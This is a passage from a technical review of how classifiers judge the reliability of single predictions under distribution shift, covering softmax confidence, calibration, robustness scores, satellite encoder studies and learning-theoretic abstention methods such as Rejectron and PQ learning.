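The uncertainty score accepted 2,139 predictions, of which 129 (6%) were wrong. But it accepted predictions for two-thirds of the patients, and a stricter threshold might also have lowered its error rate. The shift from men to women also seems to have been mild. The two checks accepted 44% of the predictions for women and 47% for men, so the experiment shows more about finding low-risk patients than about detecting a new population.

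Nicora and colleagues note that checking one feature at a time misses unusual combinations, such as a height and a weight that are each common but rarely occur together. The results also depend on the thresholds, number of neighbours and distance measure the user chooses. A more basic limit, which also applies to RUE, is that under concept shift the model can be right about every similar training patient and still be wrong about the new one.

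### How much change an answer can survive

After a shift, a prediction's uncertainty depends on how far the target domain differs from the fitted model, which nobody can measure without target labels. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring how large the difference could be before the prediction would change. RUE instead estimates how much the model would typically change if the training sample were different.

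Their method applies to generative classifiers, which estimate the joint probability of each combination of input and label. The simplest version, global robustness, replaces a share ε of the fitted distribution with an arbitrary one. The most damaging replacement puts all its probability on the input in question, paired with the second most likely label. Let Δ be the joint probability of the input and the chosen label, minus that of the input and the runner-up. The answer changes once ε reaches (1 − ε)Δ, so the robustness is

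Δ/(1 + Δ).

Δ is a difference of joint probabilities, so it is small for rare inputs, and the robustness score therefore reflects the density principle too. With two classes, if an input has a probability of 0.1 and the model is 70% confident, Δ is 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.04 and the robustness is 0.038. An input with a probability of 0.001 has a robustness of only about 0.001, even if the model is 99% confident.

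Local robustness measures how much of each of a model's component distributions one can replace, while keeping the model's form, before the predicted class can change. Naive Bayes, for example, treats features as independent once the class is known. Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and a patient's two test results have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 under A and 0.3 and 0.4 under B. The model gives A a probability of 0.48/(0.48 + 0.12) = 80%. One can replace up to about 18% of every distribution in the model and it will still predict A. If both results are ten times rarer under both classes, the probability of A is still 80%, but replacing about 3% is enough to change the prediction to B.

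Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, compared these scores with six uncertainty measures on 14 data sets. They rejected predictions one at a time, starting with the least reliable, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining predictions over all rejection rates. To create a shift, they trained naive Bayes on only 50 cases and randomly changed 20% of the feature values in the training data but none in the test data. The table shows averages over the 14 data sets.

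| Score | Ordinary training | 50 cases, 20% of values changed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.893 | 0.829 |
| Total uncertainty from ten retrained models | 0.896 | 0.834 |
| Global robustness | 0.833 | 0.801 |
| Local robustness | 0.887 | 0.842 |

Local robustness was the best score on 6 of the 14 data sets with ordinary training and on 9 under the shift. On average, it was only about one point behind the retrained models with ordinary training and about one point ahead under the shift. Global robustness did much worse, perhaps because it depends too much on how common an input is.

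The experiment changes both the amount and the quality of the training data at once. Results for one data set, on students' grades, separate the two, and the advantage of robustness there grew mainly with the share of changed values. That supports the claim that robustness works better under shift. But random errors in the training data are a very artificial shift, and a new hospital or camera would change the inputs more systematically.

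Detavernier and De Bock also combined robustness and uncertainty by averaging the two rankings, with weights tuned on the training data. The combined ranking often did at least as well as either ranking alone. For generative forests, which are sets of decision trees that model the joint distribution, the tuning mostly put all the weight on one ranking, as it did on 12 of the 14 data sets when combining uncertainty with local robustness.

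The case for robustness over plain confidence is stronger for generative forests. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) tested three ways of changing the model on 11 data sets. When they used confidence to reject the least reliable 25% of predictions, the forests were right on 85% of the rest. When they rejected 90%, accuracy fell to 81%, so the most confident predictions were less accurate than average. With all three versions of robustness, accuracy rose from about 86% to just over 90%. One of the measures based on retrained models reached nearly 92%, but robustness requires no retraining. They do not name a best score because the ranking changed with the model and the rejection rate. They leave tests under distribution shift to future work.

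*Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (2026) extends the idea to classifiers that estimate only the probability of each label for a given input, as most neural networks do. It also proves a guarantee for single predictions. If the target distribution is within a distance of 0.05 from the fitted model, for example, every prediction with a robustness above 0.05 is the label that is truly most likely for that input, though that label can still be wrong in a particular case. The distance has to account for the labels as well as the inputs, so a user without target labels can't tell which predictions the guarantee covers.

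## A model's own confidence when satellite images change

The model's confidence in its answer, also called the maximum softmax probability, is the reliability score that takes the least computation. Almost every neural classifier already produces it, so using it requires no extra computation and no access to the training data. Resampling, nearest-neighbour checks and robustness scores all take extra computation, and most also need the training data.

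A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw output, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k)

Suppose a classifier of satellite images produces logits of 4 for forest, 2 for field and 1 for water. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model answers "forest" with a confidence of 0.84. (Language models compute such probabilities too, and can also state their confidence in words.)

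The formula doesn't guarantee that 84% of such answers are right, because softmax only compares the known classes with each other. If a cloud hides the whole scene, the three probabilities still add up to 1, and the model can be very confident in one class.

### Rescaling and reordering

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant, T. The developer chooses the T that gives the correct labels of held-out examples the highest probability. With T = 2, the logits above become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "forest" falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The answer doesn't change, because the largest logit stays the largest.

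Rescaling a model's confidence scores can improve calibration without changing how the predictions rank, as with the ten invented predictions earlier. A selective classifier that defers the 20% of inputs it is least confident about then defers the same inputs as before, so its error rate on the rest stays the same. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that this is true whatever fraction of inputs the classifier answers.

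Temperature scaling is almost a rescaling of this kind. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, so dividing the logits by T can't change how examples rank by confidence. The ranking can sometimes change when there are three or more classes.

| Image | Forest | Field | Water | Confidence | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
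| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | −4 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Raising the temperature shifts probability towards the less likely classes. Image 1 has two plausible alternatives to forest and image 2 has only one, so the model's confidence drops more on image 1 and ends up below its confidence on image 2. Such changes in ranking make little difference in practice.

Deep ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, can reorder inputs much more. If five networks all give one image a 0.9 probability of "forest", the average is 0.9. If three give another image 0.9 and the other two give it 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.64. A single network might have been equally confident about both images.

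### Measuring a ranking at every answer rate

Researchers often judge a ranking by its excess area under the risk curve, where risk is the error rate among the answered inputs. For the ten invented predictions from earlier, answering only the most confident one gives a risk of 0, answering three gives 0.33, and answering all ten gives 0.40. The average risk over all ten answer rates is 0.222. A perfect ranking would put the six right answers first, giving an average risk of 0.113. The excess area is the difference, 0.109.

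In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) used this measure to compare plain confidence, temperature scaling and ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-100.

| Network | Excess area: plain | Scaled | Ensemble | ECE: plain | Scaled | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
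| WideResNet-50 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but barely changed the ranking. Ensembles reduced the excess area by 16% to 24%. Some of that reduction may come from accuracy, since ensembles are usually more accurate than a single network and the excess area depends on accuracy as well as ranking.

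Changing the order of the inputs can also make the ranking worse. The thesis recommends reordering them with vector scaling, which adjusts each class's logits separately. Rabanser and Papernot's paper on the same experiments advises against vector scaling because other researchers had found that it consistently lowers the AUROC.

### Hard to beat, and still unreliable

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) found that temperature scaling works well on familiar data but often fails under even a moderate shift. Ensembles did better under shift in its tests.

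Many researchers proposed more elaborate scores but rarely compared them with those from neighbouring fields. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared scores from four fields. The test data included wildlife photos, tissue slides, images from new classes, and 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths. The paper used the area under the risk curve instead of AUROC because some methods alter the classifier itself. A method could raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors were easy to detect.

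Plain softmax confidence was the best score overall, and Yang and colleagues later found the same in tests on ImageNet. But these results only rank the scores against each other, so the best one can still be poor.

Rabanser's thesis shows how much worse confidence can get at ranking predictions. On CIFAR-10, the excess area grew from less than 0.01 on clean images to about 0.1 under the strongest corruption. The ranking also got worse when a cancer detector was applied to tissue slides from a new hospital. Rabanser concludes that under shift, refusing the least confident cases no longer isolates the easy ones.

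### Sixteen encoders and a growing cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied the same problem in geospatial foundation models. Developers train these large networks on many satellite or aerial images so that others can adapt them to tasks such as mapping land use. They checked 152 papers about such models and found none that reported a calibration measure.

They compared 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on everyday photos, and one used random filters without any training. They kept every encoder fixed and trained only a simple linear classifier on its embeddings, a common way to use these models. The main tests covered four classification datasets, and five more datasets involved labelling every pixel.

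They then corrupted the test images with synthetic clouds, sensor noise or motion blur, each at five severities. The clouds covered about 20% of the pixels at severity 1 and all of them at severity 5. These corruptions are covariate shift as long as the correct label can still be recovered from the image, which is doubtful under complete cloud cover.

On clean images, the two groups of trained encoders were equally accurate (about 84%) and equally well calibrated. Under cloud, average accuracy fell to 34% at severity 3 and 15% at severity 5, while the excess area rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 and then 0.201.

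Part of this rise comes from the fall in accuracy alone. If a model has accuracy a and its score is random, its error rate is 1 − a at every answer rate, so the area is 1 − a. A perfect score gives no errors up to an answer rate of a. At any higher answer rate c, the error rate is 1 − a/c, so the area is 1 − a + a ln a. The excess area of a random score is therefore −a ln a. The last two columns of the table are approximate because they use this formula with the average accuracies.

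| Images | Accuracy | Excess area | Excess area of a random score | Share of the random value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.15 | 26% |
| Blur, severity 5 | 47% | 0.148 | 0.35 | 42% |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.37 | 51% |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.28 | 71% |

If confidence had ranked images as well relative to chance at cloud severity 3 as it did on clean images, the excess area would have been about 0.095, roughly half the actual figure. The other half reflects a worse ranking, although confidence still ranked images much better than chance.

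Lehmann and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improves when a model defers the 10% of images it is least confident about. The gain shrank towards zero as the corruption grew, and was slightly negative for a few encoders, which is worse than deferring at random. But this test becomes very hard to pass when most answers are wrong. At 34% accuracy, deferring a tenth of the images could raise accuracy only to 38%, even if every deferred answer were wrong.

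### Errors at the top of the ranking

Deferral removes the least confident answers first, so it can't remove a confident error without also removing the right answers ranked below it. Suppose a model is more than 0.9 confident on 30 cloudy images and gets 10 of them wrong. A threshold of 0.9 then gives an error rate of one third. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate only if right answers are more common at the highest confidences. If the 10 errors are spread evenly among the 20 right answers, a third of the accepted answers will still be wrong at any higher threshold.

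Lehmann and colleagues measured how far each corrupted image's embedding had moved from that of the clean version. They then counted the images that had moved more than the median distance and received a wrong answer with confidence above 0.9. These made up 9.9% of the test images, averaged over 15 encoders (all except the one with random filters). Only half of the images can move more than the median, so about one in five of those got a confident wrong answer. The count leaves out confident errors on images that moved less.

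The share was 14% for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those trained on everyday photos. The satellite group was also more overconfident on average in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. At cloud severity 3, its mean ECE was 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the everyday-photo group.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the embeddings of satellite-trained encoders change too little. Their similarity measure, which equals 1 if a set of embeddings keeps the same arrangement after corruption, averaged 0.82 for satellite-trained encoders and 0.61 for the others. When an embedding barely changes, the linear classifier's confidence is unlikely to drop much. The evidence is only correlational, and the groups also differ in architecture and size. One satellite-trained encoder, Panopticon, had stable embeddings but the fewest confident errors of all.

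The excess area doesn't measure one kind of harm from overconfidence. When a cloud hides everything, ranking the answers is of little use, and the model should refuse nearly all of the images. A fixed threshold would achieve this if confidence fell along with accuracy. But for almost every encoder, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the corruption grew, so a threshold chosen on clean images would accept far too many wrong answers.

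Picking the encoder with the best calibration on clean images does little to ensure good calibration on cloudy ones. Kendall's τ between the encoders' calibration rankings on clean images and at cloud severity 3 was 0.07, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

### Three repairs for the satellite classifiers

Lehmann and colleagues fitted a temperature for each classifier on 400 clean images, because a developer would rarely have labelled images of the shift in advance. At cloud severity 3, this raised average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for satellite-trained encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the others.

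Ensembles of five linear classifiers did slightly better, lowering the ECE at that severity by an average of 0.04 for satellite-trained encoders and less than 0.01 for the others. For the Prithvi encoder, the ensemble reduced the ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 but increased it by 0.027 at severity 5. This is a weak test of deep ensembles because all five classifiers received the same embedding from the same encoder, so they could differ only in how they classified it. Five separately trained encoders might have disagreed more, but training them would have taken much more compute.

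The third repair replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that averages over many possible functions and gives less confident predictions where they differ. Under heavy cloud, this roughly halved the ECE, and accuracy stayed similar. On clean images, though, it tripled the ECE, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

All of these results are for synthetic corruptions and fixed encoders. Training the whole network on the task might change them.

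### When the order survives but the scale does not

Engineering models often predict a number instead of a class, so they report uncertainty as an interval. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 ways to build intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The hardest tests included predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data and the remaining life of engines with a new kind of fault.

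The deep ensemble's intervals contained the true value 96% of the time on familiar data, but only 60% of the time in the hardest tests. The intervals still tended to be wider where the errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the seven datasets. Their width could therefore still be used to identify riskier predictions, even though the intervals badly understated the risk. The ensemble consisted of five complete networks rather than five classifiers sharing one encoder, which may be one reason it did better than the satellite ensembles, but the tasks are too different to tell from this comparison.

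Models built from decision trees failed differently. One task was to predict the heating needs of buildings with 40% window coverage after training on buildings with at most 25%. A tree model treats any value beyond its training range like the nearest value inside it. Two of the tree-based methods therefore predicted an average of 22.8 kWh/m², the value they had learned for 25%, when the true average was 25.4. Their intervals also didn't shift, and contained at most 4% of the true values. The ensemble continued the trend and predicted an average of 24.5.

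Gaussian processes again gave safe but wide intervals. On data from ship engines, one version's intervals contained every true value but were twice as wide as the entire range of values in the dataset.

### Margins, likelihood ratios and local accuracy

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang et al., 2024) proposes replacing softmax confidence with scores based on margins. The simplest is the gap between the two highest logits, which is 2 for image 1 in the example above and 1.5 for image 2. Temperature scaling doesn't change how the gap ranks images, because it divides every gap by the same number. The gap also keeps growing where confidence levels off. With two classes, gaps of 10 and 20 both give a confidence that rounds to 1.000.

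Liang and colleagues report that margins ranked answers better than existing scores for both shifted images and new classes. But with only two classes, the margin gives the same ranking as confidence. With any number of classes, a very confident error has a large margin, because its top logit must be far above all the others.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the best possible rule. By a classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a score that keeps the most right answers for a given number of wrong ones is the likelihood ratio. This is how common an input is among those the model gets right, divided by how common it is among those it gets wrong. Bayes' rule connects the ratio to the reliability r(x):

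r(x) / (1 − r(x)) = likelihood ratio × a / (1 − a),

where a is the model's accuracy. The ratio and r(x) therefore put inputs in the same order. If the ratio is 3 and the accuracy 84%, r(x) is 0.94. With the same ratio and an accuracy of 34%, it is 0.61.

Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh approximate it. One of their scores compares the distance from an input's features to those of correctly classified examples with the distance to those of misclassified ones. They also combine such distances with a margin between logits, so that each can make up for the other's weaknesses. They report better results than existing scores on image and language tasks under covariate shift.

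This approach needs enough misclassified examples to measure distances to, and a network that fits its training data almost perfectly provides few. It also depends on features that change with the shift. In the satellite study, the encoders with the most confident errors tended to be those whose embeddings changed least, so a distance score could be least informative for those encoders. Lehmann and colleagues still consider signals from inside the network more promising than confidence, though they did not test margins or likelihood ratios on cloudy images.

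Cabitza (2026), in *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI*, keeps the confidence score but changes how doctors read it. The local predictive value of an answer is the share of right answers among past cases with similar confidence. For a new prediction with a confidence of 0.91, the five closest cases in the table of ten invented predictions are the top five. Four of them are right, so the local predictive value is 0.80.

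Five cases are very few, so Cabitza also proposes a version that starts from the model's overall record and updates it with the local cases. If that record is 60% and counts as much as ten cases, the estimate becomes (6 + 4)/(10 + 5) = 0.67. A large difference between this estimate and the one from the local cases alone is a sign that the local evidence is thin or misleading.

Unlike temperature scaling, this can correct a high-confidence range where the model is often wrong. But "local" refers to similar confidence, not similar patients, so two very different scans with the same confidence get the same value. The past cases must also come from the population where doctors use the model. A value calculated on clean satellite images would stay just as high when the model makes a confident error on a cloudy image.

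There is little evidence that any of these scores keeps its advantage as a shift grows. Lawal and colleagues' results suggest that an advantage measured on source data is a poor guide to whether it will last. They tuned eight of the interval methods on source data and checked whether the improvements carried over. Improvements on the source data correlated with improvements on new source data (a rank correlation of 0.33) and under mild shift (0.40), but not in the hardest tests (0.04), where the tuned version beat the default settings 49% of the time.

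## Refusing inputs on which equally good classifiers disagree

Some learning theorists have looked instead for guarantees that hold for any target domain. They start from the fact that many classifiers usually fit the training data equally well but can give different answers to a new input. The strictest rule is to answer only if all of these classifiers agree on that input.

Suppose the correct label is 1 inside some interval on a line and 0 outside it, and we have six training examples.

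| Input | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An interval fits these examples if it starts after 2 but no later than 4, and ends at 7 or later but before 9. All such intervals give label 1 to inputs from 4 to 7, and label 0 to inputs that are 2 or below or 9 or above. Some of them disagree on any input between 2 and 4 or between 7 and 9, so the rule refuses those inputs.

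The version space is the set of all classifiers in an assumed class that fit the training data. If the true rule belongs to that class and the training labels are correct, the true rule is in the version space. Any answer on which the whole version space agrees is therefore certain to be correct, a guarantee that no reliability score provides. This holds even for inputs far from the training data. For example, if the class is intervals and the training data labels 7 as 1 and 9 as 0, every classifier in the version space labels 1,000 as 0, because an interval that contained both 7 and 1,000 would also contain 9.

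### The most that anyone can certify

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that mark some of their answers as guaranteed. A learner is reliable if its guaranteed answers are always right whenever the true rule belongs to the assumed class. The paper proves that a reliable learner can guarantee an answer only where all the classifiers in that class that fit the data (the version space) agree. If two of them disagree on an input, either could be the true rule, so any answer might be wrong.

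The guarantee holds for each input separately, whatever distribution it comes from, so it still holds under covariate shift. For example, if all source inputs lie between 1 and 9 and all target inputs lie above 9, every answer in the target domain is certain, even though the total variation distance between the two input distributions is 1, its maximum.

A shift can still change how many inputs get an answer. Balcan and colleagues measure this with a disagreement coefficient,

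Θ = the largest value, over all r > ε, of (share of target inputs on which some classifiers within r of the true rule disagree) / r,

where "within r" means differing from the true rule on at most a share r of source inputs. With enough training examples, the learner can guarantee its answers on at least 1 − Θε − δ of the target inputs on average, where δ is a small allowance for unlucky samples.

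For example, suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true label is 1 above a threshold of 0.5. Classifiers within r of this rule have thresholds between 0.5 − r and 0.5 + r, and they disagree only in that range, which contains a share 2r of the source. If target inputs are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, the same range contains up to 10r of the target. The coefficient is 2 without the shift and 10 with it. At ε = 0.01, the guaranteed answer rate falls from 98% − δ to 90% − δ.

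The same reasoning works against an attacker who moves an input before the learner sees it. Suppose the learner in the first example receives an input of 5 and must predict the label of the original input. Every point less than 1 away lies in the region where all intervals assign the label 1, so predicting 1 is correct if the attacker moved the input by less than 1. Balcan and colleagues call this distance the reliability radius and prove that no reliable learner can guarantee a larger one.

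To be certain of its predictions, the strict rule can end up refusing almost every input. Suppose all the training labels are 0. The true interval could then lie between any two neighbouring training inputs, so the rule refuses every input that isn't identical to one of them, even with a million examples and no distribution shift. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, reject the strict rule for this reason.

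### Rejectron step by step

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave up certainty about each answer in return for far fewer refusals. Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses n labelled source examples and a batch of n unlabelled target inputs. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h with as few errors as possible on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same class for a rival c with the highest score, which is the share of the batch that is still accepted and on which c and h differ, minus n + 1 times the share of training inputs on which they differ.
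3. If the best score is at most ε, stop and answer the remaining inputs with h.
4. Otherwise, refuse every input on which c and h differ, and return to step 2.

The factor n + 1 prevents the rival from differing from h on any training input. One such difference subtracts (n + 1)/n from the rival's score, which is more than differing on the whole batch could add.

An ordinary training algorithm can do the search. The user builds an artificial data set with n + 1 copies of each training input, labelled as h labels it, and one copy of each accepted target input, given the opposite label from h's. The classifier with the fewest errors on this data set is the best rival. The method refuses more than a fraction ε of the batch in every round, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

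In the case where the strict rule fails, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, all labelled 0, and a batch of 1,000 target inputs. The classifier h outputs 0 everywhere, and ε is 1%. Suppose also that 200 target inputs fall in one gap between neighbouring training inputs, 40 fall in another, and no other gap contains more than 10. The first rival is an interval around the 200 inputs, with a score of 0.2, so Rejectron refuses them. The second rival leads it to refuse the 40. No third rival scores above 0.01, so Rejectron outputs 0 for the other 760 inputs. The true interval must fit inside one gap, so at most 10 of these outputs are wrong.

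The general proof is just as short. The true rule belongs to the class and agrees with h on the training data, so it is a possible rival. If the accepted inputs that h gets wrong made up more than a share ε of the whole batch, the true rule would score above ε and the algorithm would not have stopped.

Rejectron also refuses few new source inputs. It never refuses a training input, and new source inputs come from the same distribution. Only a few rival classifiers define the refused region, and a region that simple is unlikely to exclude every training input yet contain many new source inputs.

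### PQ learning and its limits

Goldwasser and colleagues call this kind of guarantee PQ learning, where P is the source distribution and Q the target distribution. A PQ learner must ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

refusal rate on P + error rate on Q ≤ ε

for any P, any Q and any true rule in the assumed class. The number of examples it needs must grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, as must its running time.

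The bounds depend on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because an interval can include both, either or neither of two points but can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

Rejectron's bounds on the error and refusal rates are both of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Each rival classifier can add about d/n to the refusal rate on the source, and there may be 1/ε rivals, so the refusal rate can reach about d/(nε). The error rate can reach about ε. The two bounds are equal when ε = √(d/n).

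For intervals with 10,000 examples of each kind and δ = 5%, the full formula limits errors to 26% of target inputs and refusals to 13% of source inputs. With a million of each, the limits are 3% and 1.5%. When the source and target are the same, ordinary learning has a much lower limit, of order d/n. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no PQ learner can do better than order √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled target inputs. Halving the limit therefore takes about four times as many labelled examples, compared with twice as many in ordinary learning.

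Refusals are limited on the source because no fixed limit is possible on the target. If the target inputs are completely unlike the source inputs, a good learner may have to refuse nearly all of them. The refusal rate on the target is at most the rate on the source plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. A second bound is more informative for familiar kinds of input. If a learner refuses 1% of source inputs, the refused inputs that are at most five times as common in the target as in the source make up at most 5% of the target.

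Kalai and Kanade obtain a faster rate by giving each refusal a fixed penalty c, where an error has a penalty of 1. Their method chooses which inputs to refuse so as to minimise the worst total penalty that any true rule in the version space could cause. The expected penalty per target input is at most

c × (total variation distance) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

For intervals with 10,000 examples of each kind, a refusal penalty of 0.1 and a distance of 0.4, this is 0.04 + 0.006 = 0.046. The √(d/n) lower bound does not apply to them because they minimise the total penalty on the target and set no separate limit on source refusals.

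### Why one input is not enough

Suppose a spam filter is right 99% of the time. A spammer finds one message that gets through and sends 1,000 slightly altered copies. A filter that evaluates each message separately will probably accept them all, because it accepted the first. When the messages are examined as a batch, the similar copies show up together, and a rival classifier that differs from the filter only on those copies gets a high score. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this can also happen without an attacker. Scans of patients with a new lung disease might each look normal to a classifier trained before the disease existed, but be suspicious as a group.

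The decision about one input therefore depends on the rest of the batch. In the interval example, Rejectron would answer an input alone in its gap but refuse the same input if it had 200 neighbours there. The answer is no less likely to be right in the second case, but an error would affect many more inputs.

To test the idea, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lowercase letters. They built two test batches of 48,000 images each, and half of each batch was ordinary lowercase letters. The rest of the first batch was capitals. For the rest of the second, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing a single pixel in each copy too slightly to see.

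They ran the simplest form of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that ignores the labels, rather than Rejectron itself. This form trains a single classifier to tell source images from target images, and refuses those that look most like target images. With a suitable threshold, it refused few source images and left few errors among the accepted target images, for both batches.

SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain but sees no target inputs in advance, also did well on the capitals, with an error rate of 0.8%. On the batch with copied errors, its error rate was 77%. That figure probably describes only the copies, because the other half of the batch was ordinary letters, which it almost never got wrong. The test was easy for URejectron, though, because the copies were almost identical to each other and made up half the batch.

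### What the limit means for a single answer

Unlike the strict rule, which certifies each answer, Rejectron only limits the error rate over a whole batch. In the interval example, ten of the 760 accepted inputs could share a gap and all be wrong. Because Rejectron only accepts or rejects each input, its output would not distinguish these ten from the other 750. A user who wants to double-check the riskiest accepted answers needs another score to find them.

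The limit also applies to errors as a share of all target inputs, including refused ones. If the limit is 5%, a batch of 1,000 can contain 50 wrong answers. If Rejectron refuses 900 of those inputs, half of the 100 answers it gives could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The error rate among accepted answers can therefore be as high as the limit divided by the fraction of inputs answered.

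### When the rule changes or the class is wrong

Both the strict rule and Rejectron assume there is no concept shift. Suppose the true interval starts at 3 in the source but at 4.5 in the target. An input of 4.2 should then be labeled 0, but every interval that fits the training data labels it 1. The strict rule therefore certifies the wrong label, and Rejectron accepts it too. Goldwasser and colleagues state that they don't address this kind of shift.

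Choosing a class of classifiers that excludes the true rule can cause the same failure without any shift. Suppose the true rule gives label 1 from 3 to 5.5 and again from 6.5 to 8. The labels of all six training examples in the first table are still correct. But an input of 6 should get label 0, and every one-interval classifier that fits the examples gives it label 1.

A user could guard against this by allowing unions of two intervals. The second interval could then lie almost anywhere, and there could be a hole between any two neighbouring examples labelled 1, so the strict rule would refuse everything except the six training inputs. The guarantee is therefore most useful when a user has good reason to assume a small class, and users rarely have one for images or patient records.

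This problem is severe for large neural networks because they can fit so many patterns. In the example of images stamped "2025" and "2026", a network could use the stamp to agree with h on every training image and disagree with it on every target image. Rejectron would then refuse the entire target domain, even if all of h's answers were right.

Wrong training labels are another difficulty. If the first table also had an input of 6 mislabeled as 0, no interval would fit and the version space would be empty. Balcan and colleagues extend the strict rule by admitting every classifier whose training error is below a chosen level. An answer is then accepted when all these classifiers agree on it, but it is certain only if the true rule is among them.

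Goldwasser and colleagues also analyze Rejectron when some classifier in the class has an error rate of at most η in both domains. They prove that no method can then guarantee that the error rate on the target and the refusal rate on the source are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%. Rejectron comes close to this limit when it gives less weight to disagreements on the training data. But checking η requires target labels, as does checking λ in the domain-distance bounds.

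Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using refusals as a substitute for representative data. Commercial systems that classify gender from photos made far more errors on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data contained mostly light-skinned ones. A PQ learner might instead refuse to classify those faces, which could also harm the people in the photos.

### A check model for single errors

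Neural networks need some other restriction on the rivals. In *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020) use rivals adapted to the target domain. They first train a "check model" to classify source examples correctly while making its internal features for source and target inputs look alike. They then train it to disagree with the model under test on as many target inputs as possible, as long as its source error and the difference between the two sets of features together stay below a limit.

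The rate at which the check model and the tested model disagree estimates the tested model's average error. This estimate was within 2 to 7 points of the true error on average. For a single input, the user treats the tested model's answer as an error if the check model gives a different answer.

Chuang and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, house numbers and photos of office objects. The F1 score for detecting errors, which combines the share of errors flagged and the share of flags that are correct, ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. These scores are hard to judge without knowing how often the models were wrong, because flagging every answer from a model that is wrong on 80% of inputs also gives an F1 of 0.89.

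The method depends on the adapted models being good. Chuang and colleagues describe a very flexible network that matches the features of the two domains perfectly but pairs each source class with the opposite target class, so it classifies every source input correctly and every target input incorrectly. As a check model for a two-class problem, it would flag every correct answer and approve every wrong one. In their experiments, adding too many layers to the part of the network that computes the features raised the target error by up to 20 points.

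### Making the search feasible

Rejectron requires a training algorithm that always finds the classifier with the fewest errors, even on the artificial data set with reversed labels. For linear separators, which split inputs with a flat boundary, finding that classifier can take exponentially long. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) avoids this search by assuming that the source inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction.

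The method looks for a polynomial whose squared value is much larger on average in the target than in the source. It refuses inputs where this value is extreme, because almost all of them are foreign to the source. It repeats this until no such polynomial remains. A polynomial classifier fitted to the labelled source data then also works on the remaining target inputs.

This gave the first PQ learners for linear separators and decision trees whose running time is polynomial in the number of features. They also tolerate wrong labels, with an error that depends on λ. They are efficient in theory, but for linear separators with wrong labels, the exponent of that polynomial is of order 1/ε⁴, or about 10,000 when ε is 0.1, before constants. Without wrong labels, the exponent grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

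Goel and colleagues also improved methods that accept or refuse a target domain as a whole. Earlier efficient methods could refuse a domain because of a tiny shift. The new ones accept any domain whose total variation distance from the source is below a level of order ε.

### Handing control back to an expert

A robot or driving system makes a long series of decisions, and one bad action can lead it into situations it was not trained on. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to such systems with an algorithm called SeqRejectron. The learner receives recordings of an expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations in the new environment. For example, a company might have full data from its own cars but only dashcam videos from another city.

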